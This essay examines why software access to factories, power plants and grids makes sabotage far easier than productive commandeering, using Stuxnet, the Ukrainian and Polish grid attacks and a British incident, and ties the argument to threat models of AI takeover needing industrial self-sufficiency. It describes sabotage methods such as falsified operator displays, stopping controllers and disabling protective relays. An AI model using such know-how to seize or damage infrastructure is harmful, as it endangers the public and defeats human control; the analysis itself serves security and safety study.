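# Why an automated plant is easier to sabotage than to put to new use, and what that implies for AI takeover

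## How automated plants are controlled, and the claim that they are easier to break than to use

An automated plant is a factory, power station or utility in which computers run most of the machines. A refinery operator spends much of the shift watching screens, and an electricity company can operate switches at a distant substation from a central control room. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office IT that handles email, orders and payroll.

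Because software moves the machines, an intruder who reaches the software may be able to move them too. Disruption stops or degrades a plant's output without lasting damage, while destruction leaves equipment that must be repaired or replaced. Both are sabotage when done deliberately. Productive commandeering means taking control of a plant without its owner's consent and getting useful output from it, and the claim at issue is that this is much harder than sabotage. The claim matters for ordinary industrial security and for AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, because such systems would eventually need self-sufficiency, the ability to keep their hardware, power and supplies going without human labour.

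### One signal, from sensor to screen

A plant that makes wood glue might have a steam-heated tank that must stay at 60 °C. In its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security, the US standards agency NIST describes the basic unit of control as a loop in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller calculates a response, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, acts on the process.

Richard Wyman (2017) describes the signal's path in *Consider the consequences*. He is a control engineer at Idaho National Laboratory and has evaluated more than 100 control systems. The sensor sends out an electric current proportional to what it measures, typically between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the glue sensor's range is 0 to 100 °C, a tank at 55 °C produces 12.8 milliamps. That current runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves,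 motors and switches. The PLC converts the current into a number and compares it with the setpoint, the value it is programmed to hold. Since 55 is below the setpoint of 60, the program calculates a wider opening for the steam valve, say 75 per cent, and converts that figure back into a current. The valve moves, the tank warms, the sensor's current rises, and the loop runs again. According to NIST, one cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

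Operators monitor and command a plant or network through software called SCADA. It collects readings from many controllers, displays them, raises alarms, and sends operators' commands, such as a new setpoint, back to the controllers. On a single site, engineers often speak of a distributed control system instead, but it does a similar job. Wyman notes that the controllers usually keep running if SCADA fails, but an operator at a SCADA screen can do nothing if the controllers are down. Every command with a physical effect, good or bad, goes through a controller's output.

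Neither side of that output is visible from the other. Someone watching only the valve could not tell whether a refinery's network or a garden-sprinkler timer had moved it. Someone on the network can read the screens, labels and controller programs, but cannot see how the engineers designed the physical half of the loop or how quickly this glue thickens as it cools. Understanding how a particular plant's equipment and materials behave is called process knowledge, and much of it is unwritten.

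### Safety systems and trips

Engineers design each plant to run within a range of conditions called its operating envelope, and several layers of protection keep it there. The ordinary controllers contain interlocks, which are rules such as "stop the pump if the pressure at its inlet falls too low". Hazardous plants also have a safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that shuts the process down into a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. Devices that contain no software back up the safety system. They include relief valves, disks that burst at a known pressure, circuit breakers, and walls around tanks.

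Wyman recalls an operator who doubted that any attacker could do more damage than he and his colleagues had already done by mistake. Operators regularly send the wrong command, or the right one too late, but because of the layers the result is usually just an overflowing tank or a batch that has to be thrown away.

This protection has gaps. Usually only hazardous sites such as refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants have a separate safety system, and some organisations have put theirs on the same network as the ordinary controls, so a single intrusion might reach the controls, alarms and safety system. A mechanical pressure switch cannot be reached over a network, which is why Wyman favours non-digital protection where the risk justifies the cost.

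The layers also serve only to protect people, equipment and surroundings. Wyman warns that the standard method for analysing them does not suit losses of production or product quality. A trip keeps the plant safe by stopping it. Safety systems therefore make a plant harder to destroy but not much harder to stop, and they do nothing for the quality of the glue.

### Three layers of an attack

*To kill a centrifuge*, Ralph Langner's study of the Stuxnet malware that targeted Iranian uranium centrifuges, divides a cyber-physical attack into three layers. The attacker uses the IT layer to spread the malware and the control system layer to manipulate the controllers. The damage happens in the physical layer, through a weakness in the equipment, such as a rotor that breaks when it spins too fast. Each layer requires different skills. Skill with office networks is common among criminals and intelligence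 services, familiarity with industrial controllers is rarer, and knowledge of what will break a given machine belongs mostly to the people who design, run and repair it.

How high a barrier this is remains in dispute. Langner argues that physical attacks do not require the resources of a state, since the tactics carry over from one target to another. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017), note that attacks on industrial controls have been called both easy and impossible, and argue that the difficulty depends on the goal. Opportunistic disruption can be within reach of people with public tools, but changing a process in a chosen way, unnoticed, takes what they call process comprehension. On the small, simplified test system they built in their laboratory, no single device held all the information an attacker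 would want. A full-size plant would be more complex.

### What access can yield

The entries below rank the possible outcomes, from watching a plant up to making it produce something new. They are rough and describe the typical case.

| Outcome | Access | Process knowledge | Materials | Staff | Physical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | A view of the plant's data | Little to copy data, more to interpret it | None | None | None |
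| Stopping | A hold on any one essential part | Little | None | None | None |
| Destroying | Command of controllers, often with a way past safety systems | Much, for a reliable result | None | None | None |
| Taking the normal output | Lasting control, and a way to collect the product | What the operators already know | The usual supplies, without a break | Operators, repairers, hauliers | Little, beyond rerouting the product |
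| Making a different product | Lasting control of the whole line | A new process, worked out on this equipment | New supplies | The same people plus process engineers | Usually new tools, vessels or piping |

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper for the security training body SANS, calls simple disruption "significantly easier" than manipulating a process by design. Merely searching an industrial network for devices may interrupt communications that the plant depends on, so an intruder can disrupt production by accident, but making a usable product requires deliberate control.

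Reliable destruction is one of the harder tasks. Assante and Lee expect an attacker who wants a dependable physical effect to build a tool for the specific site and test it on similar equipment, perhaps after buying the hardware. A difficulty scale from the SANS Institute (2016) distinguishes effects that an attacker can cause with low confidence from those with high confidence. A saboteur who does not much care which machine breaks, or when, can accept low confidence, but a producer cannot, because it has to turn out good batches consistently.

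Taking the plant's normal output is a different kind of problem, because the owner has already solved the hard technical parts. The glue plant has its recipe, resin deliveries and trained crew, but the intruder still needs a way to keep all of them in place and get the drums out of the gate. Electricity is easier to get out than glue, because it leaves by wire, while glue needs lorries, drivers and paperwork.

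Suppose instead that the intruder wants the same tank to make hand cream. This needs other ingredients, a cleaned or relined vessel, a different mixer, a machine that fills tubes, and someone who knows why cream separates. The intruder can't get any of these by changing a controller's settings. If the plant had been built to switch between creams and glues, much of this would already be in place, so the difficulty of this last step depends on the plant as well as the intruder.

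### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the case for the asymmetry runs as follows.

1. A plant yields useful output only while many conditions hold together: suitable materials arrive, the equipment works, the settings fit the materials, power and cooling stay on, and people do the jobs that no machine does.
2. If any one essential condition fails, the useful output stops.
3. Software access usually lets an intruder break at least one of those conditions.
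4. Software access alone rarely supplies all of them, because materials, staff, physical changes and unwritten process knowledge lie outside the software.
5. Production takes time, and an owner who notices the intrusion can cut the network, the power or the deliveries before it is finished.
6. So the access that is enough to stop a plant is usually not enough to commandeer it, and falls further short when the intruder wants a new product.

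The general reason is in the first two premises and has little to do with computers. Production works only if several conditions all hold, so it fails if any one of them is missing. The same is true of baking a cake, performing surgery or launching a rocket.

The argument depends most on its premise about what software cannot supply, which is also the easiest premise to attack. A plant that is already running has the conditions it needs, so an intruder who wants its normal output can use them, at least until the staff notice or supplies run low. The premise also weakens as automation spreads, because software can control more of these conditions when machines load the feedstock, change the tools and remove the product. Staff may also keep working for an intruder because they are paid, threatened or deceived, in which case the intruder need not replace them.

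The claim that software access is enough to stop a plant has exceptions too, because an attacker who can easily disrupt production can't always keep it disrupted. NIST advises operators to design plants that can switch from full automation to manual operation, and a plant that can do this and has a full warehouse may miss few deliveries, if any.

Catalogues of past attacks are consistent with the claim that automated plants are easier to break than to use, but do not prove it. The research organisation MITRE maintains a widely used list of what intruders do to industrial control systems. It has 12 kinds of impact, including loss of control, loss of safety, damage to property, lost revenue and the theft of operational information. Productive use of the plant is not among them, although MITRE does note that a process may appear to function as expected after an intruder has altered it for some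 longer-term benefit. Productive use may be missing because it is hard to achieve, but it may equally be missing because few people have wanted a stranger's factory when they could buy the goods, steal them or demand a ransom.

### Twelve conditions at nine in ten

A small calculation shows how quickly a conjunction becomes demanding. Suppose that a batch comes out right only if 12 independent conditions hold, and that an intruder gets each one right with probability 0.9. The chance that all 12 hold is 0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times:

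0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

An intruder who has a 90 per cent chance of getting each of 12 conditions right will still fail about 72 per cent of the time. With 30 conditions, the chance of success falls to about 4 per cent. To reach even odds with 12, the intruder would need to get each one right about 94 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the conditions are independent. If the same skill lay behind all 12, so that an intruder who got one right nearly always got the others right, the chance of success would rise from 28 per cent towards 90 per cent.

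The example has two flaws, and both make the asymmetry look larger than it is. The first is that most of the 72 failures would not wreck the plant. Safety systems turn most errors into a harmless shutdown, and many of the rest only spoil a batch. An intruder who wants to destroy equipment must also reach the right controller, know the machine's weak point and get past whatever protects it. If that took six conditions, each with the same 0.9 chance of being met, the intruder's chance of success would be about 0.53. That is higher than the 0.28 chance of successful production, but destruction would still be much harder than stopping the line. The arithmetic therefore supports the gap between stopping and producing much more firmly than the gap between destroying and producing.

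The other flaw is that the calculation allows only one attempt, while a producer who can retry learns from failed batches. Suppose each failed batch reveals which conditions were wrong, and the intruder corrects each of those with the same probability of 0.9. After two batches, any given condition is right with probability 0.99, and all 12 are right with probability of about 0.89. After three batches, the probability that all 12 are right is about 0.99. Factories go through something like this whenever they start up a new line, and their owners expect the cost of a bad first batch.

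Real failures are seldom so informative, since the cause of a lump in the glue, for example, is not obvious. Retrying also uses up feedstock and working equipment, and it takes days or weeks without interference. An intruder on a network can rarely count on that much time, because the first spoiled batch may alert the staff, but someone who physically controls the site might.

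## Stuxnet: sabotage that required detailed knowledge of the plant

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In the late 2000s it damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world, according to Langner. Almost none of these infections caused physical damage, because the worm tampered only with industrial controllers whose configuration matched the ones at Natanz.

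The worm had two versions. Someone uploaded a sample of the first to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concludes that this version was apparently active by late 2007. The second appeared in 2009, and the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda came across it in the summer of 2010.

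Journalists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) retells the story from books by David Sanger and Kim Zetter. President George W. Bush faced a choice between backing an Israeli air strike and relying on negotiations that might fail, so he asked his staff for a third option. They proposed a cyber operation, known as Olympic Games. The attribution is well supported because Sanger interviewed American officials who had taken part, but Aanonsen warns that the public record of such a secret operation is patchy and selective.

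### What the makers knew about Natanz

A uranium centrifuge is a cylinder that spins gas at very high speed. Natanz had thousands of them, piped together in groups of 164 called cascades. Iran's model, the IR-1, was based on a European design stolen by the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimated that up to ten per cent normally broke each year.

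Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke and by building a protection system that kept the plant running when some failed. When a centrifuge began to shake, valves cut it off from its neighbours and a crew replaced it. Cutting off too many at once raised the gas pressure in the rest, so Iran added more valves to release the excess gas. Langner argues that Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this system.

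The first version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system. It took over the controllers that ran the valves and pressure sensors. Each controller served up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. Most of the time Stuxnet passed signals through unchanged. When conditions in the plant met very specific criteria, it caused gas to build up in the centrifuges and kept the pressure relief from responding. Meanwhile, operators saw a loop of 21 seconds of normal readings recorded earlier. The software also monitored the state of the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before hundreds of them failed together.

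Stuxnet's makers had to know the plant's sensors and valves almost one by one. They also had to understand its pressure relief system. Langner thinks Iran developed that system itself, because Pakistan seems never to have had enough centrifuge breakages to need one, so Khan's old drawings would have been little help.

Because the attack was fitted so closely to the plant, one oversight by its makers or one change to the plant could have left it with no effect. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in a cascade.

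The second form was about a tenth as complex. It ignored the protection system and attacked the drives that set the speed of the rotors, the spinning parts. About once a month, it suspended the normal control program for up to an hour and ran the rotors at speeds that strained them. It didn't need to replay recordings, because rotor speed normally stays constant and any display would have kept showing the last value. Langner thinks an experienced engineer would eventually have caught it. Staff without ear protection might even have heard a hall full of machines slow down and speed up again.

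Even this cruder version required a good deal of knowledge of the target. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, compared the code with what officials had told them about the IR-1. The speed the code treated as normal was within about 0.1 per cent of the official figure, and the highest speed it set was close to the maximum the aluminium rotor could withstand. The code also checked for particular makes of drive. The IAEA did not know which drives Natanz used, so if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's creators had information that the agency lacked.

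Langner thinks nobody could have learned enough about the plant by studying network traffic and computer settings at Natanz. He suspects that the cyber operation drew on the people who had earlier sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with doctored equipment. Albright's institute later wrote, as quoted in the Iran Times, that "only an insider could have obtained so much detail". That may be too strong. Langner had assumed that the plant's layout was secret until he went through Iranian television footage frame by frame and found control-room screens that showed the piping, the sensors and the order of the machines. But the footage would not have shown how the gas behaved when the pressure rose.

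### How much damage it did

Stuxnet is usually said to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond inferred this figure from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about that many, roughly six cascades' worth and a little over a tenth of the 8,692 that inspectors had counted in November 2009.

The trouble was concentrated in one block of 18 cascades. The number enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to ten by August and six by November. The inspectors' report of February 2010 listed 11 of the 18 as disconnected. Those 11 cascades contained 1,804 centrifuges, which were not necessarily broken.

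At a breakage rate of ten per cent, a plant of that size would lose some 870 machines a year, so the total is less striking than the fact that so many failed within a few months, mostly in one place. Albright and colleagues considered other causes, chiefly a batch of badly made parts, which they did not rule out. But they found it odd that the second block Iran built would be worse than the first, and bad parts would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Langner notes that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected, and that the faults in the 2009 inspection data could in theory have had another cause.

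Production of enriched uranium rose during the same months. The number of operating centrifuges rose over the following year from just under 4,000 to about 4,800, according to IAEA figures reported in Oneindia's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 Iranian nuke fuel centrifuges a year ago* (2011). Enrichment stopped for a time in November 2010, and Iran did not explain why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised Stuxnet as a possible cause but put a question mark after it.

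In December 2010 Langner expected the next inspection to reveal many more losses. The inspection did not change the estimate by Albright's institute, which in February 2011 was still about 1,000 centrifuges out of 9,000, according to the newspaper Dawn. The institute had also grown more doubtful about sabotage by cyber attack. A passage quoted in *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, suggests that centrifuges may be harder to destroy this way than people often believe. By the end of 2011, Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered.

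Langner nevertheless estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years. Since output was rising, any delay must have been in how fast it grew, which is much harder to measure than the number of broken machines. Albright and colleagues allow for this possibility, because production stayed far below what the machines were designed to achieve.

### Whether the makers wanted more

Langner argues that the attackers deliberately kept the damage modest. In the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that destroying all the running ones at once would have set Iran back no more than the same two years, and would have alerted Iran's engineers to the attack. He adds that an earthquake destroyed 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges in 1981 and Pakistan still built nuclear weapons. Slow, unexplained breakage did similar harm and also made Iran's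 engineers doubt their own competence.

The code is better evidence. The first form stopped short of mass destruction, although by Langner's analysis, letting it continue would have wrecked hundreds of machines per infected controller. In the second form, the makers made no attempt to disable the protection system, although the worm still carried software they had written that could do so.

This shows that the makers held back, but not why. They may have thought slow damage more effective, as Langner believes, or they may have wanted more damage but feared discovery. Albright and colleagues left the question open. In their view, Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number without being noticed. They also thought safety equipment outside the worm's control might have saved some machines, in which case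 the makers' restraint only partly explains the limited damage.

### Could others do the same?

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay tests what he calls the Cyber Revolution thesis, that the internet favours weak attackers over strong ones, makes attack easier than defence, and lets attackers escape retaliation by staying anonymous. He argues that Stuxnet, the thesis's main example, supports the opposite conclusion. In his account, the complexity of turning software into a weapon made attack harder and defence more feasible than people assumed, and the advantage went to states that were already strong.

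Lindsay gave more detail in *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Lucas Kello, a scholar of international relations. The Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the expertise that the American and Israeli agencies had already paid for. The attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance, while Iran had spent little on defence, relying on default passwords and leaving known flaws unpatched. Once the worm became public, security researchers around the world analysed it for Iran at no charge.

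Lindsay treats the restraint in the code as a limit on what such attacks can achieve, because an attack that depends on secrecy has to stay small enough to avoid detection.

Kello replied that the harm from cyber attacks was growing from case to case. He listed the disruption of Estonia's banks and government, the paralysis of Georgia's central bank, the loss of hundreds of centrifuges at Natanz, and a virus that disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil company. When Lindsay asked where all the major attacks were, Kello responded, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" States may hold back for fear of retaliation, so the lack of catastrophes doesn't prove that the weapons are weak. Kello was less interested than Lindsay in whether cyber attacks win wars. He worried that groups outside any government could cause enough harm to start a crisis between states.

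Langner shares some ground with both. He accepts that Stuxnet itself took the resources of a state, above all for intelligence and testing. He denies that its imitators would need them, for several reasons:

- Stuxnet's makers went to great lengths to disguise the damage as poor reliability. Langner puts the cost of hiding the attack at well over half the development budget, and an attacker who wants the credit can save that money.
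- Natanz was unusual, but power stations, substations and chemical plants buy standard control equipment from a handful of suppliers. An engineer who knows one such plant can use most of that knowledge at the next, and control engineers are not so well paid that nobody could recruit them.
- An attacker with many similar targets can put up with failures. Damaging one substation achieves almost nothing, whereas damaging a number of them together might bring down a grid.
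- Once experts have worked out a technique, programmers can package it as a tool for people who don't understand it.

Lindsay and Langner disagree largely because they have different attacks in mind. Lindsay describes a covert, precise attack on a single guarded site, and his case for that is strong. Langner predicts open and rather careless attacks on ordinary plants, but admits he can't explain why they had not already happened when he wrote.

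How far knowledge of one plant carries over to another remains in dispute. Knowledge of controllers carries over best, because they are standard products. Knowledge of what will break a particular machine carries over only where the machines and the process are also alike, as they may be in two substations but would not be in a substation and a brewery. Aanonsen notes that the part of Stuxnet that did the damage was specific to Natanz and of no direct use elsewhere. This counts against copying the code, but it does not refute Langner's claim, which is about copying the method.

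Aanonsen, writing in 2025, finds that cyber operations in international conflict have been far less severe than people predicted just after Stuxnet. Lindsay would attribute this to the difficulty of such operations and Kello to states' restraint, and the record fits both explanations. Two later scholars whom Aanonsen discusses disagree along the same lines. Lennart Maschmeyer argues that an operation that gains in speed, intensity or control tends to lose in the other two, while Jason Healey replies that states had not yet been willing to take greater risks.

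Attacking many plants helps a saboteur, but not someone who wants to use the plants to make goods. An attacker who sent half-understood commands to fifty factories might stop ten of them, but would be unlikely to get usable goods out of any.

### What the same access could have produced

If the makers of Stuxnet had wanted enriched uranium for themselves, they would have had advantages that few intruders will ever exceed. They controlled valves and motors across several cascades, and they knew more about the plant than the inspectors did. The operators, meanwhile, believed the plant was running normally.

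Even with control of the plant's controllers, the attackers would have got nothing out of it. Commands could open valves but not supply the material to flow through them. People had to unbolt broken centrifuges and fit new ones. The product collected in containers inside a guarded Iranian site that international inspectors visited regularly, and the controllers could not move those containers out of the site. A different product would have been even harder to make, because welded pipes connected the machines and rearranging them would have required major building work.

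Stuxnet relied to some extent on the material and labour that Iran was already supplying. Iranian crews kept replacing the machines it broke, which probably helped to keep it hidden, since staff who were used to frequent breakages had less reason to suspect an attack. But the crews were running the plant for Iran, and an intruder who could not get at the containers had no use for the extra output, however well the deception worked.

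Better commands could not have got much more out of the machines either. Langner estimates that the IR-1 reached at most half its theoretical performance, probably because Iran ran it at low pressure to spare the rotors. The weakness was in the metal and the workmanship, so an intruder trying to help Iran would have faced the same limit as Iran's own engineers.

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm had to arrive on portable drives or contractors' laptops and act on instructions written in advance. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers through which the makers had been monitoring and updating the worm elsewhere. According to Langner, they could not have called the attack off, because nothing in the worm could clean an infected controller. Sabotage was possible under these limits, but running a production line would have required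 a reliable connection and someone on site, because the operator has to respond when a pump wears out or a delivery turns out to be impure.

Stuxnet supports the asymmetry between sabotage and new use about as clearly as one case can for materials, labour and removal of the product, but not for knowledge. Langner infers that the makers must have tested their software on a working set of IR-1 centrifuges with real uranium gas inside, because empty machines respond quite differently. Lindsay cites a *New York Times* report of January 2011 that described Israeli tests of the worm as crucial. If Langner is right, the attackers had to be able to run the process on a small scale before they could reliably damage it.

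Preparing the sabotage was not obviously quicker than getting a plant to work. The attackers were experts, and they took several years to plan the operation. Langner reckons that Pakistan went from nothing to successful production in two years, while Iran, with more money and newer controls, took over ten. The comparison is imperfect because both countries had their own sites, staff and materials, which the attackers lacked. But it does undermine the idea that only an expert can run a plant's machines, while anyone who can get into its computers can wreck them.

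Stuxnet's makers, however, used much of their expertise to hide the attack and limit the damage. The second version of the worm was far simpler than the first, mainly because its makers had begun to care less about discovery, and it is the version that most accounts link to the broken centrifuges. Someone who only wanted to stop Natanz for a week, and didn't mind Iran knowing why, could probably have done it with even less knowledge, because the plant already had equipment for shutting down a cascade when something went wrong.

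## Attacks on electricity grids in Ukraine and Poland

Stuxnet's makers attacked one guarded site and tried to stay hidden. Attackers who black out an electricity grid can't hide the result for long, because everyone who loses power notices.

A grid carries power from generators along high-voltage transmission lines, then along lower-voltage distribution lines to homes and businesses. Substations connect the lines and contain transformers, which change the voltage, and circuit breakers, which are heavy switches that can interrupt a large current. Grid companies operate many of the breakers remotely through SCADA software. An intruder who gains access to it can open the breakers and cut off every customer downstream without knowing how any particular turbine or boiler behaves.

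### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders did this to three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. About 225,000 customers lost power and at least 27 substations went offline, according to Packt's *Analysis of a real-world cyber-physical attack*.

The preparation took much longer than the blackout. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University traces the operation to at least six months before the blackout. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer traces it further back, to malicious emails that reached one of the companies in the spring of 2014. The intruders got into the office networks by email, stole the passwords that staff used for remote access, and learned to use the control software.

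The main account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre. The intruders opened the breakers through the operators' own screens, much as an operator would have done. They also tried to slow the recovery by wiping computers, damaging the devices that link substations to control rooms, switching off backup power supplies, and flooding a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

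Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The longest outages lasted about six hours, according to SecurityWeek. The companies took far longer to repair their automation, and for months they sent people out to run parts of their networks.

### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, breakers opened at one transmission substation north of Kyiv. Ukrenergo, the national grid company, lost about 200 megawatts of supply, roughly a fifth of what the capital uses at that hour. Staff switched to manual control and reconnected everyone in about 75 minutes.

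This time malware, which researchers call Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, sent the commands. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) notes that no earlier attack on a grid had used malware to produce the physical effect itself, since in 2015 people had done that part by hand. The American industrial-security company Dragos concluded in its report *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the malware's makers had designed it for reuse against grids in other countries. By Maschmeyer's count, the group had been targeting Ukraine's electricity companies for about two and a half years by the time of this attack. The blackout was shorter than the first, and *Anatomy of an attack* calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" next to what the malware could have done.

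### Open breakers and damaged machines

Opening a breaker separates metal contacts but leaves the lines, transformers and generators on either side intact. Service returns once somebody closes the breaker, from a control room or at the substation. Grid staff do this after storms, reconnecting customers in stages so that a surge in demand doesn't overload the lines.

Large transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes and manufacturers build them to order, so replacing a ruined one can take a year or more. A saboteur who wants a lasting blackout therefore has to break equipment, which a few lines of software can do under the right conditions.

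In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory ran an experiment called Aurora on a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. A generator has to turn in step with all the others on its grid. If a breaker disconnects a generator and reconnects it after it has drifted out of step, the rest of the grid wrenches the rotor back into line, and the shock travels through the shaft into the engine. The engineers used software to do this repeatedly. The machine shook, threw off pieces and filled with smoke, and within about three minutes it was beyond use.

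Unlike an intruder, the engineers owned the generator, had chosen how to connect it, and could work without anyone intervening. Power companies can fit relays that prevent an out-of-step machine from being reconnected. No publicly known attack has destroyed a generator in this way, so Aurora shows that the damage is possible but provides little evidence of how often an intruder would succeed.

In 2019 Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, argued that the 2016 attackers had wanted lasting damage too. In his reading, the blackout was only the first step. The malware then deleted files so that operators could no longer see the state of the substation, and tried to disable the protective relays, which detect faults and open a breaker before the current can harm equipment. Operators would hurry to restore power by hand and reconnect the lines without protection against faults. According to Dragos,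 the attempt on the relays failed because the malware sent its messages to the wrong network addresses.

Slowik inferred this plan from the code, and nobody outside the group can confirm it. The inference is fair, though, because a tool for disabling relays has no obvious use in a short blackout. It is much less clear that the plan would have worked, because it needed a fault or surge while the lines were live and unprotected, and it depended on staff reacting as expected. One mistake ruined the attempt to disable the relays, but the breakers still opened. A year later, Triton, malware written for the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, followed the same idea of attacking protection first.

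### Ukraine, 2022

In April 2022, during Russia's full-scale invasion, the same group prepared a second version of Industroyer to attack the high-voltage substations of a Ukrainian energy company. Western governments identify the group, known as Sandworm, as a unit of Russian military intelligence. Sandworm had been inside the company's network since at least February. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the Slovak security company ESET found the malware, and Ukrainian officials said they had prevented a blackout.

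Sandworm succeeded that October. According to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, it had reached another Ukrainian utility's control network by June, and may have had access to the SCADA software for up to three months. On 10 October, the day Russia fired missiles at power plants and substations across the country, Sandworm used a function of that software to open breakers. Two days later it wiped computers in the utility's offices. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many customers lost power, for how long, or how the utility restored it. Mandiant thought the group might have developed the grid part of the attack in as little as two months.

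### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks in Poland came during a spell of snow and low temperatures. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. It attributes them all to one attacker and compares them to arson.

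At the wind and solar farms, the intruder reached the substations that connect each site to the grid. These are usually unmanned, and many of the devices inside still had their factory passwords. The intruder altered settings on one operator's computer as early as 8 December, and on the 29th corrupted or erased the controllers that pass readings and commands between the farms and the distribution companies. The companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

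The intruder destroyed equipment, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska believes the intruder had enough access to interrupt generation too, but calculates that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Part of the attack was crudely automated. Devices stopped working in order of network address, and where an attempt on one failed, the devices after it in that part of the network escaped.

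At the large heat and power plant, the first signs of an intruder date from March 2025, nine months before the attack. Somebody copied the database of staff login details and showed a particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. CERT Polska could not be certain that this was the same person or group that attacked in December. In that attack, the attacker tried to wipe the plant's computers all at once, but security software on the computers detected and blocked the attempt.

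CERT Polska learned only later that a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, had been a target. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska (2026) announced the results in August. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the intruder got in from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with both sites. Such connections are common in Poland, and many owners had trusted them because they were not part of the internet.

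The intruder began searching that network on 18 December and spent about a week exploring the plant. Around seven in the morning on the 29th, the intruder put several controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the plant's water treatment equipment stopped. Half an hour later, while the intruder was still in the network, the operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

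Maintenance was under way at the time, and the staff assumed at first that a contractor had made a mistake.

The intruder could stop the turbine without understanding steam, because every controller has a stop mode and the intruder needed only to reach it and select it. The intruder also looked for some motor drives in the wrong place and never connected to them, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance. The mistake mattered little for sabotage, because stopping a few other devices was enough. Someone who wanted to run the plant would have needed to reach those drives, or at least to know what they did.

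### A British generator, July 2026

The evidence for a similar outage in Britain is weaker. In August 2026 the Sunday Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days in July. The UK's energy department confirmed "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). Michael Shanks, the energy minister, wrote that nobody had lost power and called the generator "tiny", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Four days offline and a threshold already under review*. He did not name the site or the attacker.

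The government has confirmed an incident, but not its length or who caused it. An industry source who knew about the official briefing gave some support to the figure of about four days in The Guardian's *UK's small power plants face continued cyber risk after Iran-linked hack*. The site appears to have been a small gas plant. Experts told Security Magazine that the attackers might have reached only an auxiliary controller, such as one for a water tank, since losing the water would also stop the plant.

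If the four-day figure is right, this small generator was out of service for longer than any customer in Ukraine lost power in 2015 or 2016. Staffing may be the reason. Britain has hundreds of small gas plants with nobody on site, and most stand idle for much of the year, so repairs are seldom urgent. In Poland, by contrast, the operators were already in the building. How long a plant stays stopped depends on what the intruder did and on how quickly people can get there with backups.

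### Maschmeyer's trade-off

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains why years of effort against Ukraine produced a few hours of power cuts. To turn a system against its owner, an intruder has to find its weaknesses, learn how to do harm with them, and avoid discovery until the last moment. In his account, this forces a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Working fast leaves less time to learn the system, so the effect is likely to be small or unpredictable. A larger effect involves more equipment, so the owner has more chances to notice and more can go wrong. Keeping tight control takes time and usually means attempting less.

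The 2015 attack was slow and had limited effects. The 2016 attack was more ambitious, but part of its malware failed. Maschmeyer cites NotPetya as an example of attackers losing control. This destructive malware entered Ukrainian companies in 2017 through an update to accounting software. It spread within hours to firms around the world, including Russian ones, and caused billions of dollars of damage.

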